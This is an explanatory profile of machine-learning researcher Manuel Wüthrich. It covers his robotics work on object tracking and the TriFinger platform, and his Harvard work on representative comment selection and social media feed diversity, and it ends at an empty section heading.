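# Manuel Wüthrich: from robotics research to computational social choice at Harvard

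## Career and basic concepts

Manuel Wüthrich is a machine-learning researcher. Until about 2021, he wrote mostly about how robots can locate objects from noisy camera images and learn to handle them. He then went to Harvard University and took up computational social choice, a field that shares few researchers with robotics. It studies algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. His work there includes generative social choice, a framework in which a language model writes candidate statements for a group and a voting-style algorithm with proven guarantees selects among them.

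The May 2025 version of the *Manuel Wüthrich* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 23 conference papers, six journal articles and 27 preprints, all with co-authors. Many of the preprints are earlier versions of the same papers. Wüthrich is first author of seven of the conference papers, all on robotics, state estimation or optimization. Most of the Harvard papers list their authors alphabetically, as theorists tend to do, so his usual place as last author doesn't indicate what he contributed.

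### Robotics in Zurich and Tübingen

Wüthrich's earliest paper in the bibliography, from 2012, is about using nonvisual information to align depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. He wrote it with Peter Pastor, Ludovic Righetti, Aude Billard and Stefan Schaal. In 2013 he published a method for tracking objects with a depth camera, developed with Schaal and Jeannette Bohg.

Schaal directed the Autonomous Motion department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, a German research institute for perception, learning and robotics. The 2013 paper is indirect evidence that Wüthrich was there by that year. The Max Planck Society's publication database explicitly lists him in the department, alongside Schaal and Bohg, in its entry for a paper by Issac, Wuethrich and colleagues that appears to be their 2016 work on object tracking.

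His doctoral thesis is very probably *Uncertainty in Robotics: Tractable Inference and Policy Optimization* (2018), from ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. This is inferred from the examiners and the subtitle. Three of the four examiners, Schaal, Bohg and the ETH professor Andreas Krause, are his co-authors, and the subtitle matches the two subjects of his robotics papers, which are estimating what a robot cannot observe directly and improving the rule it uses to choose actions.

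Doctoral researchers in Tübingen can earn their degrees from ETH Zurich, as Wüthrich did. ETH and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems opened a joint Center for Learning Systems in 2015. According to the institute's *Scientific Report 2016–2018* (2019), the center's doctoral fellows have supervisors at both institutions and receive their doctorates from ETH. Associated doctoral students employed by Max Planck can also graduate from ETH. It is unclear whether Wüthrich belonged to either group. His education before the doctorate is also unclear, since his institutional profiles list no earlier degree.

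Schaal left the Max Planck Society on 30 April 2018, the year of the thesis. Wüthrich stayed at the institute as a postdoctoral researcher in the Empirical Inference department, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Manuel Wüthrich* page. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher, heads the department, and his name first appears beside Wüthrich's in 2019. A database entry for a paper by Naveau, Martius and colleagues, apparently one from 2020 on a dataset of real robot movements, also lists Wüthrich in that department. His work from these years includes TriFinger, an open-source three-fingered robot, and several papers on whether skills and representations learned in one setting transfer to another.

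### Harvard and afterwards

Wüthrich began to change subject before he moved to Harvard. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Postdoc.Mobility* (2021) list of 200 fellowship recipients, all early-career researchers, includes him with Harvard as his host and a project called "Dynamics of Deliberation". Applications were due by 1 February 2021, so he had settled on group deliberation as a topic within months of the TriFinger paper, while much of the robotics work was still unpublished. Robotics papers with his name on them kept appearing until 2023, so the publication list alone would suggest a later switch.

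The best source for Wüthrich's Harvard years is the September 2026 curriculum vitae of David Parkes, a computer scientist who works on market design and has been dean of Harvard's engineering school since October 2023. Parkes (2026) lists Wüthrich as a postdoctoral fellow from September 2021 to April 2024, jointly with Ariel Procaccia, a specialist in social choice who was himself a postdoc with Parkes from 2009 to 2011. Parkes lists Wüthrich's first position afterwards as research scientist at Midjourney, which makes the AI image generator of the same name. Many of the other postdocs who overlapped with Wüthrich became assistant professors, though one joined OpenAI.

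That line is the only evidence for the Midjourney post. It has no dates, and "first position" means the first job after Harvard, so it does not establish that he was still at the company in 2026. But it outweighs the older web pages. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Manuel Wüthrich* page and his Max Planck profiles still have a first-person note that he is "now" in Harvard's EconCS (economics and computer science) group. That note has been out of date since the spring of 2024.

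Wüthrich's publications don't show what he has done since leaving Harvard. The newest work in the bibliography is a preprint on language models in markets for information, which he wrote with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Schölkopf and four others. It came out in March 2024, a month before he left. The papers that conferences published later in 2024 had circulated as preprints in 2023. The profile *Manuel Wüthrich* on csauthors.net, a site that compiles publication lists automatically, lists at least 38 papers between 2012 and 2024 and none after that.

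Wüthrich has put very little on record in his own name. The same short note says he is interested in "decision making in groups" and in how machine learning affects society once people use it in practice, and that he previously worked on robotics, reinforcement learning, representation learning and state estimation. His profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists Bayesian filtering, reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control as keywords. He appears to have given no public talks or interviews, and written no posts, on AI risk or AI governance. Any more specific view that could be attributed to him comes from a paper he co-wrote.

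### Estimating and acting

A robot never observes the state of the world directly. It gets measurements, which are noisy and incomplete, and it has to infer the rest. A Bayes filter is a procedure for doing this over time: it predicts a hidden state, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. What it carries from one moment to the next is a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state. Write x for the present state, x′ for the previous one and z for the new measurement. Then

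new belief in x ∝ p(z | x) × Σ p(x | x′) × old belief in x′

where the sum runs over all previous states x′. The sum is the prediction. The factor p(z | x), the probability of this measurement if x were true, is the correction, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results until they add up to one.

Suppose a cup is at place A with probability 80% and at place B with probability 20%, and that between two camera images there is a 10% chance that someone moves it to the other place. The predicted probability for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for B. Image-recognition software that is right nine times in ten then locates the cup at B. Multiplying each prediction by the probability of this result gives 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074 for A and 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234 for B. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, B has a probability of 76% and A has 24%. A second measurement pointing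 to B would raise its probability further.

This is simple arithmetic with two places, but it is much harder with a real object, because the hidden state is the object's pose (its position and orientation in space), which takes six numbers to describe. A grid with a hundred steps along each of the six dimensions has a trillion cells, and a tracker would have to update all of them many times a second. Practical filters therefore use approximations, such as the particle filter, which represents uncertainty by a set of sampled guesses. Much of Wüthrich's early work is about making such approximations fast and accurate enough for a robot to use while it is grasping something.

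Knowing where the cup is does not tell the robot how to move its fingers. Reinforcement learning is a way to get from the one to the other: it trains a controller by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. After each action the robot receives a reward r, which might be higher the closer a cube is to its target, and training adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected value of

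r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below one that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nobody has to write down how the fingers should push. Somebody does have to write down the reward, and the policy will improve at whatever the formula measures, whether or not the designer meant it.

The usual obstacle is that a policy may need millions of attempts. A simulator can run them quickly, but its friction and contact forces are never quite right. On a physical robot, every attempt takes time and wears out parts. Robotics groups therefore put much effort into sturdy, inexpensive hardware and into methods that learn from recorded attempts.

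### Voting and representation

Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter ranks the options consistently. For example, suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by majority vote. No rule can eliminate such conflicts, so researchers define properties that a good rule should have and prove which rules have them. Researchers in computational social choice also study how long a rule takes to run and how much information about the voters it requires.

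Approval voting is one of the simplest voting rules. Each voter approves any number of options, and the options with the most approvals win. It suits online discussions because people already click to agree or disagree with each other's comments, and there can be several hundred comments, too many to expect anyone to rank.

Approval voting can represent a group poorly when there is more than one winner. Suppose 100 people discuss a local question, and a moderator wants to show three comments that represent the whole discussion. 51 participants approve every comment in one set and no others, while the other 49 approve every comment in a second set and no others. Approval voting picks all three comments from the first set, because each has 51 approvals and each comment in the second set has 49. Someone who read only the selected comments would not learn that almost half the participants disagreed.

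The three comments chosen by approval voting collect 153 approvals between them, and no other three collect more. Maximizing this total is sensible when a group is picking three dishes for a buffet at which everybody eats everything, but it is a poor aim if the comments are supposed to represent the participants. Swapping one comment for one from the second set would represent them better and lower the total only to 151.

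Justified representation formalizes this complaint. It requires that when k options are chosen for n voters, every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common option must include at least one voter who approves a chosen option. The threshold is n/k because, with k places to fill, a k-th of the electorate has a claim to one of them if its members can agree on an option. In the example, n/k is 100/3, or a little over 33. The slate (the set of k comments chosen to represent a group) fails the requirement because the 49 voters exceed this threshold and agree on an entire set of comments, yet none of them approves anything on the slate.

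Requiring only one satisfied member per group is stricter than it may seem, because the condition covers every large enough group, including groups inside other groups. If ten of the 49 also liked a comment from the first set, the remaining 39 would still be above the threshold, in agreement and without a comment, so the slate would fail. At least 16 of the 49 must approve of something on the slate before the rest, at most 33 people, are too few to be entitled to a comment.

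The condition also has limits. Two comments from the first set and one from the second satisfy it, but so do one from the first and two from the second, even though the first set has more supporters. If the split had been 70 to 30, the condition would have guaranteed nothing to the group of 30.

A simple procedure always meets the condition. It picks the comment with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining people until there are k comments. In the example, the first pick comes from the first set and removes 51 people, the second comes from the other set and removes 49, and the third can be anything. In general, if a group of at least n/k people all approved a common comment but none of them approved any comment on the slate, that common comment would have been available at every step with at least n/k supporters remaining. Each of the k picks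 would then have removed at least n/k people. Together the picks would have removed all n people, so no such group can exist.

The procedure assumes that everyone has voted on every comment, but on a platform with thousands of comments, each person sees only a handful. Wüthrich and four co-authors took up this problem in their 2023 paper on incomplete votes.

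## Robot perception and the TriFinger platform

A decade before the paper on incomplete votes, Wüthrich was working on how to track objects that a camera can only partly see. His 2013 tracker estimates an object's pose even when the hand of the person or robot holding it covers part of it. *Probabilistic Object Tracking using a Range Camera* (Wüthrich, Pastor and colleagues, 2015), the preprint version of the tracker paper, gives the details.

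### Tracking a partly hidden object

Besides a depth camera, the tracker needs a 3D model of the object and a rough starting pose, which is easy to supply if the object is standing on a table. It is a particle filter, so its belief is a set of sampled poses. For every new image it goes through these steps:

1. It moves each sampled pose forward. If a person is holding the object, the move is a small random shift and turn. If the robot is holding it, the move follows the robot's own commands, plus some random error.
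2. It computes from the 3D model what distance each pixel should show if that pose were right.
3. It compares this predicted image with the real one and gives the pose a likelihood, allowing for the chance that something blocks the object in any given pixel.
4. It updates each pixel's probability of being blocked.
5. It draws a new set of poses from the old one, favoring those with high likelihoods.

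The third step is the difficult one, because a reading that is too short can mean either that the pose is wrong or that the pose is right and a hand is in front of the object. Scoring a pose properly requires adding up the probability of the image over every possible pattern of blocked and visible pixels. The tracker's images have 128 × 96 = 12,288 pixels, so there are 2^12,288 patterns, a number with 3,700 digits.

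Treating the pixels as independent gets rid of this sum. Take two pixels, and write v₁ for the probability that pixel 1 is visible and gives the reading it gave, b₁ for the same with pixel 1 blocked, and v₂ and b₂ for pixel 2. The sum over all four patterns is

v₁v₂ + v₁b₂ + b₁v₂ + b₁b₂ = (v₁ + b₁)(v₂ + b₂)

so one can add up each pixel separately and multiply the results. The same holds for any number of pixels. In the tracker each bracket has four terms, because a pixel may have been visible or blocked in the previous image as well as in this one. That makes I sums of four terms, or 49,152 terms per pose, which a computer handles easily. The assumption is false, of course. A hand covers a whole patch of the image, so a blocked pixel usually has blocked neighbors. Wüthrich and his co-authors accepted this for the sake of speed.

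The paper's parameters are enough to work through a single pixel. Suppose the object is visible there with probability 0.8. The paper sets the chance that a visible pixel is still visible a second later to 0.9, and the chance that a blocked one has cleared to 0.3. After one second the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. (The camera delivers 30 images a second, so the real change from one image to the next is much smaller.)

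Now a sampled pose predicts a distance of 1 m, and the camera reads 0.6 m. If the object is visible, this must be a stray reading. The model sets aside 1% for those and spreads it evenly over the camera's 6 m range, which gives a probability density of about 0.0017 per meter. If the object is blocked, the obstacle can be anywhere in front of it. The model assumes that half of all lines of sight hit something within the first meter, and the density at 0.6 m comes out at about 0.91. So

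visible: 0.78 × 0.0017 ≈ 0.0013
blocked: 0.22 × 0.91 ≈ 0.20

and the probability that the object is visible in this pixel drops to 0.0013 / 0.2013, or about 0.6%.

The blocked pixel then barely affects the pose estimate. A pose that predicts 1.05 m makes the 0.6 m reading only about 3% less likely than the first pose does. If the camera had read 1 m, that reading would have been roughly 200 times as likely under the first pose as under the second, assuming a measurement error of 1 cm. The visible pixels therefore determine which poses the tracker keeps. The tracker doesn't discount a blocked pixel permanently, since a second later its probability of being visible is back at 30%.

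A blocked pixel shows only that the object is somewhere beyond 0.6 m. A bell curve can't represent "farther than this", so the tracker samples poses instead of using one of the faster filters built on bell curves. It samples only the pose and calculates the blocking probabilities exactly, a combination known as a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter.

On one core of a 3.3 GHz processor, the tracker evaluated 200 poses per image in real time. Wüthrich and colleagues tested it in three scenarios: a person moving the object, a robot holding it firmly, and a robot holding it while a person pushed it around in the grip. They had no independent record of the object's true position, so they compared the results with an older tracker that follows markers on the object through a stereo camera. The two agreed closely when the robot held the object, while estimates from the robot's joint sensors were far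 off because the cables that drive its arms stretch under load. When a person held the object and covered some markers, the marker tracker gave wrong estimates for about four seconds and the new one did not. The results are plotted as curves without error figures. They support the claim that the method can match marker tracking and cope better with a hand in the way, but they show little about its accuracy in millimeters.

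In their 2016 work on object tracking, Issac, Wüthrich and colleagues replaced the samples with a robust Gaussian filter, which uses a bell curve but limits how far outlying depth readings can shift it. In *Probabilistic Articulated Real-Time Tracking for Robot Manipulation* (2016), Garcia Cifuentes, Issac and colleagues tracked the robot's own arm by combining depth images with joint sensors, which update every few milliseconds but have errors that change over time. They kept the 2013 model of a pixel but not its record of which pixels were blocked. Tracking an object in a robot's hand is still unreliable enough that *ISyHand* (2025) discarded the episodes in which its tracker lost the cube, and *FINGR* (2026) put coded markers on its Rubik's Cube.

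### A robot that can run unattended

By 2020 Wüthrich had moved on to robot hardware. Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020) argued in *TriFinger* that work on manipulation was slow because experiments were expensive. Commercial robot hands typically cost at least €50,000, break easily on contact, and need someone standing by the emergency stop.

TriFinger costs about $5,000 to build from 3D-printed shells and off-the-shelf parts. Its three fingers, loosely modeled on a thumb, index finger and middle finger, hang over a table. Each finger has three motorized joints and a soft tip. The finger design comes from the leg of an open-source four-legged robot and uses little gearing, so a finger that hits something gives way instead of breaking. Three cameras surround the workspace so that at least one always has a view of the object.

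The software sends commands to the motors a thousand times a second. A user's program needs only two operations, which are to add a command to a queue and to read a past or present measurement. Between the program and the motors sit five safety checks:

- If commands arrive late, the software shuts the robot down.
- If the computer crashes, the motor electronics time out and switch off.
- If a joint turns past a set angle, a controller brings it back.
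- A cap on the torque keeps the motors from overheating.
- Simulated friction keeps the fingers from moving too fast.

TriFinger's fingers are free to hit each other because the hardware can withstand the collisions. This matters for reinforcement learning, which begins with more or less random movements. In one demonstration, a controller learned from scratch, in 23 minutes of robot time, to move the fingertips to within about 2 cm of random targets. TriFinger also threw objects several meters and drew with a pen, but a person had first guided the fingers through those motions, so they demonstrate the hardware's abilities rather than a learned skill. In durability tests on a single finger, a belt broke after 79 days of continuous motion and a shell after 72.

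The institute in Tübingen built eight sturdier copies and put them online. Researchers anywhere can submit a program, which runs on a randomly chosen robot, and then download the recorded data. An object tracker reports the pose of the cube or other object ten times a second. *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (Allshire, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) credits the tracker to Wüthrich and three others.

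### The first two competitions

The Real Robot Challenge, a competition held in 2020, 2021 and 2022, used these robots. Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021) describe the first two rounds in *Real Robot Challenge*. In 2020, teams qualified in simulation and then had to use the real robots to move a 6.5 cm cube, and later a thin 8 cm block, to random goals. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from pushing the object along the table to holding it in the air at a given position and orientation.

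The score was the negative of the error, summed over a two-minute run. The error ranged from 0 to 1 and the software computed it 120,000 times per run, so a perfect score was 0 and the worst was −120,000. Harder levels had more weight. The winning team, which described its work in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021), scored −21,428 with the cube on the hardest level, an average error of 0.18. The other five teams in the final ranking had average errors between 0.37 and 0.52. Half of the error measure on that level was based on orientation, and a random orientation adds about 0.35 on average, so a team could have roughly matched the best of those five by putting the cube in the right place and ignoring its orientation.

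The top teams all used hand-written sequences of simple motions, such as tipping the cube over, gripping it and lifting it, and none relied mainly on machine learning. The tracker could not reliably measure how far the thin block had turned around its long axis, so the organizers dropped that rotation from the score. *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (2021), in which participants later compared their methods, concentrated on the cube, partly because its pose estimates were much more reliable.

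In 2021 the cube had to follow a series of goals, with a new one every ten seconds after the first. This time a team using reinforcement learning won, with a median score of −11,586. A team that had extended one of the hand-designed methods from 2020 came second with −14,714. Bauer and colleagues found that the two solutions behaved very differently. The hand-designed controller gripped the cube firmly and rarely dropped it, but moved slowly. The learned one moved fast, dropped the cube more often and quickly picked it up again, which an engineer probably wouldn't have designed it to do. Its reward depended only on the distance to the goal at each moment, so moving fast made up for a few drops.

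The second task in 2021, which no team solved, was to arrange 25 dice in a given pattern. The score was the number of pixels, across three camera images, that showed dice outside the target areas.

### From simulation to the real robot

Allshire and colleagues, including Wüthrich, trained a controller entirely in simulation and then ran it from across the Atlantic on a robot in Tübingen. The task, the hardest from 2020, was to hold a cube at a given position and orientation. One graphics processor simulated 16,384 robots at once and ran four billion steps in about a day. Each simulated robot had slightly different friction, weights and sensor noise, so the controller couldn't depend on any exact value.

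The main finding concerns how to describe the cube's pose. Rewarding the controller separately for position and angle requires deciding how many degrees of rotation error should count as much as a centimeter of position error. The alternative is to measure how far each of the cube's eight corners is from its target position, which puts both kinds of error in the same unit. For example, turning the cube by 22° about a vertical axis moves every corner by about 1.8 cm.

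A trial succeeded if the cube came within 2 cm and 22° of the goal. Each controller had 40 trials. The one that used corners in both its reward and its input succeeded 82.5% of the time, and the one that used corners only in its reward succeeded 77.5% of the time, a difference of two trials. The two controllers with separate rewards for position and angle reached 60% and 55%. The reward clearly matters, but the experiment was too small to show that the input does. The researchers also tried other shapes and got good results for most of them, but only in simulation, because the remote robots came with a single size of cube.

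### Learning from recordings

A simulator isn't always available or good enough. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues tested whether a controller can learn from recordings alone, without trial and error. They trained expert controllers in simulation with a version of Allshire's method and recorded them on six real robots. Each dataset had 16 hours of pushing a cube or 20 hours of lifting and turning one. The paper credits Wüthrich with helping to conceive the study and the robot, while other co-authors ran the experiments.

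The best of five learning algorithms, critic regularized regression (CRR), imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem to lead to higher rewards. Trained on expert recordings, it succeeded in 87% of pushing attempts, against 92% for the expert itself, and in 57% of lifting attempts, against 66%. Other algorithms did far worse on the real robot than in simulation. AWAC, for example, succeeded in 75% of simulated lifting attempts, against 87% for the expert, but in 24% of real ones. Adding sensor noise to the simulator lowered performance only gradually, so noise can't fully explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the soft fingertips and the complicated physics of contact contribute to it.

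When trained on half of the expert lifting recordings, CRR succeeded 38% of the time. The rate fell to 17% when the researchers added an equal amount of recordings from a weaker controller. An ideal algorithm would have ignored the additions or learned from them.

The 2022 competition set teams the same problem. As Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues (2023), in *Real Robot Challenge 2022*, report, teams had to learn pushing and lifting from the recordings and could not use any other data. They could test their controllers on the robots, but got back only scores and videos. The score was the total reward over an episode, which was higher the closer the cube stayed to its goal. Lifting counted for more because its episodes were twice as long. The success rates were:

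| | Push, expert data | Push, mixed data | Lift, expert data | Lift, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers in the recordings | 92% | 51% | 66% | 40% |
| 1st: excludedrice | 82% | 83% | 48% | 46% |
| 2nd: decimalcurlew | 80% | 71% | 28% | 13% |
| Shared 3rd: superiordinosaur | 80% | 69% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared 3rd: jealousjaguar | 79% | 59% | 25% | 3% |
| CRR, for comparison | 87% | 84% | 54% | 29% |

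The winners, Qiang Wang and Robert McCarthy of University College Dublin, used plain imitation. Their advantage came from cleaning the mixed data first. They took the few highest-scoring recordings, trained a neural network to recognize the expert's behavior in them, used it to find more expert recordings, and repeated this until they found no more. This worked very well, but the mixed data came from just one good controller and one bad one, and recordings whose quality varies gradually would be harder to sort.

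CRR had a higher success rate than the winners on three of the four datasets and a much lower one on the fourth. It had an advantage on lifting, since the researchers had tuned its settings in simulation. One of the third-placed entries, by Shanliang Qian, combined imitation with a fix for the object tracker that ignored late or uncertain pose estimates and smoothed the rest. The entry scored slightly higher overall than the other third-placed team, which had used a more sophisticated learning algorithm.

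### The platform today

On its *The TriFinger Robots* page, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems still invites researchers to apply for time on the eight robots and gives building instructions for the cheaper version. The page also links to CausalWorld, a simulator for changing properties such as the mass, size and color of objects to test whether a learned skill transfers to new conditions. The page is undated, so it is unclear how many of the robots are still running. The tasks are still in use. *Variation-aware Temporal Correspondence for Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning*, a computer-vision paper from November 2026, uses TriFinger as one test of whether features learned from video help a robot imitate 100 expert demonstrations.

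## Choosing comments, ranking posts and eliciting information

In 2022, the year of the last Real Robot Challenge, Wüthrich and four Harvard colleagues posted *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022). Its main example is Polis, an open-source platform that local and national governments have used for public consultations. Participants write short comments and click to agree or disagree with other people's. The Taiwanese government commissioned a consultation system based on Polis, which has led to new rules for ride-sharing and financial technology. In the ride-sharing discussion, people submitted 197 comments, and each participant voted on an average of 10.57, or about 5%. If a platform picked those comments at random, fewer than three participants in a thousand would vote on both comments in any given pair.

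Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. This is approval voting, so it can leave out a 49% minority entirely. Polis also groups participants with similar opinions and shows comments that set each group apart from the others. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping method has produced interesting results, but nobody has proved that the comments it selects represent the participants.

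### Scoring a slate

The paper builds on proportional approval voting, an older rule that gives every possible slate a score. A voter's first approved comment on the slate counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the score is the average over all voters. In the earlier 51/49 example, with three places to fill:

- Three comments from the larger side score 0.51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.935.
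- Two from the larger side and one from the smaller score 0.51 × (1 + 1/2) + 0.49 = 1.255.
- One from the larger side and two from the smaller score 0.51 + 0.49 × (1 + 1/2) = 1.245.

The rule picks the second slate. Finding the best slate is computationally hard in general, but the score also provides a simple test for justified representation. If a slate lacks justified representation, adding the comment that the unrepresented group shares would count 1 for each of at least n/k voters and raise the score by at least 1/k. So a slate passes if no comment would raise its score by that much.

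The same test covers a stronger condition, extended justified representation, which requires that any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who agree on ℓ comments include someone who approves at least ℓ comments on the slate. If everyone in the group approved fewer, at least one of the shared comments would be missing from the slate. Adding it would count at least 1/ℓ for each member. The group makes up at least ℓ/k of the voters, so its members would together contribute at least ℓ/k × 1/ℓ, which is again 1/k.

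### Why fixed questions fail

The simplest way to collect votes is to decide in advance which comments each participant will see. Halpern and colleagues proved that this takes too many questions, even under generous assumptions. In their simplified model, a query covers up to t comments and returns the exact share of the whole population that approves each combination.

Suppose an algorithm must choose a slate of two comments, and each query covers two comments. Half the voters approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. The slate has to include comment 1, because its supporters are half the electorate and approve nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the algorithm can't tell them apart unless some query covers two of them. Without such a query it has to guess, and a random pair of the three includes comment 1 with probability 2/3.

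These three comments can be hidden at random among m comments, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. An algorithm that queries one pair in 18 has at most a 3/18 = 1/6 chance of including one of the three pairs that matter, so its chance of success is at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. With 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and the number grows with m². An algorithm that can choose queries based on earlier answers would first find the comments that have support and then query those together. This takes a number of queries proportional to m.

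When queries are fixed, longer slates can require more of them. A similar construction with seven comments shows that slates of six or more can require on the order of m³ queries. For long slates, a computer search for harder cases then led to a lower bound of order m¹¹, at which doubling the number of comments multiplies the queries by 2,048. For a slate of ten, another theorem in the paper implies that order m⁷ queries are enough, which is still far too many with hundreds of comments.

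### Letting earlier votes guide later questions

The alternative is an adaptive algorithm, which uses the votes so far to decide what the next participants see. The basic version works like this:

1. Start with any k comments as the slate.
2. Show new participants the whole slate plus a few other comments, until every comment has enough votes.
3. Estimate how much each comment outside the slate would add to the score.
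4. If the largest gain is at least about 1/k, put that comment on the slate, remove the one whose loss costs least, and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop.

Participants have to see the slate too, because a new comment is worth less to people who already approve of something on it.

If the algorithm starts with three comments from the larger side of the 51/49 split, adding one from the smaller side would raise the score by 0.49, which is more than 1/3. Dropping one of the original three lowers it by 0.51/3 = 0.17, so the swap raises the score by 0.32, to 1.255. The largest gain from adding another comment is then 0.49/2 = 0.245, which is below 1/3, so the algorithm stops. It would also have stopped at the slate that scores 1.245, where the largest gain is 0.255, so it guarantees representation but not the best possible score.

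Each swap raises the score by at least 1/k², and the score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which limits the number of swaps. With exact queries, the total number of queries is of order mk² log k. For 197 comments, a slate of five and 20 comments per query, the formula gives at most 742 queries.

Each real participant can answer only for themselves, so the algorithm has to ask many of them to estimate each gain. The bound rises to order mk⁶ log k log m participants, with very large constants. For the same example, at 95% confidence, the formula gives more than four billion people. It still gives about 13 million if only groups twice as large have a guaranteed claim to representation. The theorem shows how the requirement grows with the number of comments, but it is not evidence that the method works with a few hundred participants.

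The researchers therefore designed a version that uses votes more efficiently. The basic algorithm discards all votes after each swap and shows every comment equally often, even obviously unpopular ones. The improved version keeps old votes, including those from people who haven't seen the whole current slate. Suppose someone approves a new comment, rejects two of the three on the slate and hasn't seen the third. The new comment counts either 1/2 or 1 for that person, which still gives a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm shows new participants the comments with the highest upper limits and makes a swap once the limits show that the score will rise. Its worst-case bound is higher by a factor of k, but this may only be because the proof isn't tight.

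### Tests on Polis and Reddit

Halpern and colleagues simulated both versions on 13 Polis datasets, including one from the Taiwanese government's discussion about Uber. They queried between 87 and 1,000 voters per dataset and had each one vote on 20 comments, from a total of between 31 and 1,719. With slates of five, seven and ten comments for each dataset, they had 39 problems and ran each ten times.

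The performance measure is 1/k divided by the largest gain still available, so a value of 1 or more certifies extended justified representation. The improved algorithm reached 1 in 83% of cases and never fell below 0.75. The basic version often scored below 1 because it had too few voters. Ordinary approval voting scored below 1 in 38% of cases, although the researchers gave it everyone's votes on every comment. A slate that scores below 1 may still be representative, so each method may have failed less often than it scored below 1.

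The simulation's result is encouraging, but it relies partly on synthetic opinions. The simulation needed answers that real participants had never given, so the researchers used matrix factorization, a standard technique that predicts missing votes from the votes of similar people. They also removed comments with more than 60% approval, which would have made the task trivial. They tuned the number of votes per comment on separate data instead of using the number the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the settings they used.

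For a more polarized test, they combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. The algorithm had to choose ten of 2,135 comments after 608 people had each voted on 20, less than 1% of the comments. Approval voting with full information scored only 0.68. About 60% of voters approved of seven or more of its ten comments, while about 25% approved of one at most. The adaptive method with exact queries reduced that 25% to less than 10%. The improved version, with 20 votes per person, scored close to 1 and distributed approval similarly.

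### What adaptivity costs, and later work

Early voters influence what later ones see. The paper mentions this in a single clause, as a reason someone might prefer fixed questions, and doesn't analyze it. Its proofs assume that participants are drawn at random from the population. If a campaign sent its supporters in on the first day, they could keep a comment from looking promising, and fewer later participants would get to vote on it and correct that impression. Comments submitted late may also have too few people left to vote on them. The researchers suggest a submission deadline, which Polis has used before.

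Two of Wüthrich's co-authors later extended the query model from approvals to rankings without him. In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) proved that partial queries can't reliably identify the candidate with the most first places. In the worst case, even someone who knew exactly how the population ranks every set of m − 1 of the m candidates could do no better than guess. Approvals are easier to piece together because in this model a person's opinion of one comment doesn't depend on which others are on the screen.

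More recent work tries to reduce the number of questions by making stronger assumptions about voters. Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026), in *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information*, give every candidate a position on each of d issues and assume that a voter approves the candidates that fall within her tolerance on every issue. One question can then rule out many candidates, for example whether she would reject every project more economically focused than a given one. With a large enough electorate, the expected number of questions per voter is of order d log(dk), regardless of the number of candidates. The algorithm checks its proposed slate and, if the check fails, asks everyone for their full preferences, so the result is always representative. This approach seems to suit budget proposals, but Polis comments are free text, so someone would first have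 to give each comment a position on every issue.

### Variety in a social media feed

Wüthrich, Procaccia and Halpern also worked on social media, where algorithms choose posts to hold people's attention. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) calculated how much engagement a platform must give up to show everyone a mix of content.

The model divides tweets into T types and gives each user a probability of retweeting each type. In every round, users see retweets from the accounts they follow, plus up to one unit of tweets that the platform picks for them. Engagement is the expected number of retweets once the system has stabilized. The diversity requirement is that every user must see at least an amount δ of every type in each round.

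A platform can always meet it by showing each user δ of every type and spending the rest on whichever type generates the most retweets. This diverts at most (T − 1)δ from the favorite, so it costs at most that share of engagement. The main theorem adds a second upper limit of

Tδ(1 − α/β)

where every user's average retweet probability across the types is at least α, and no single probability exceeds β. With four types, δ = 0.1, α = 2% and β = 4%, the cost is at most 20%, against 30% from the simple argument. If users liked all types equally, it would be zero. The formula is easy to derive for a network in which nobody follows anybody. The theorem's contribution is to show that retweets never make the limit worse.

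The researchers then estimated the loss of engagement from Twitter data about abortion and gun control, collected in June and July 2016. In the abortion data, a δ of about 0.03 reduced engagement by 5%, and a δ of about 0.07 reduced it by 10%. The simple worst-case limits for those values of δ are 9% and 21%, so the estimated losses are about half the limits. The losses were even smaller when the researchers scaled up the retweet probabilities.

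However, these types represent opinions poorly. The researchers derived them from hashtags that appear together, and one of the four types in the abortion data includes both "prolife" and "prochoice". A user could see all four types and never see the opposing view. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether more varied feeds reduce polarization.

### Honest forecasts and information for sale

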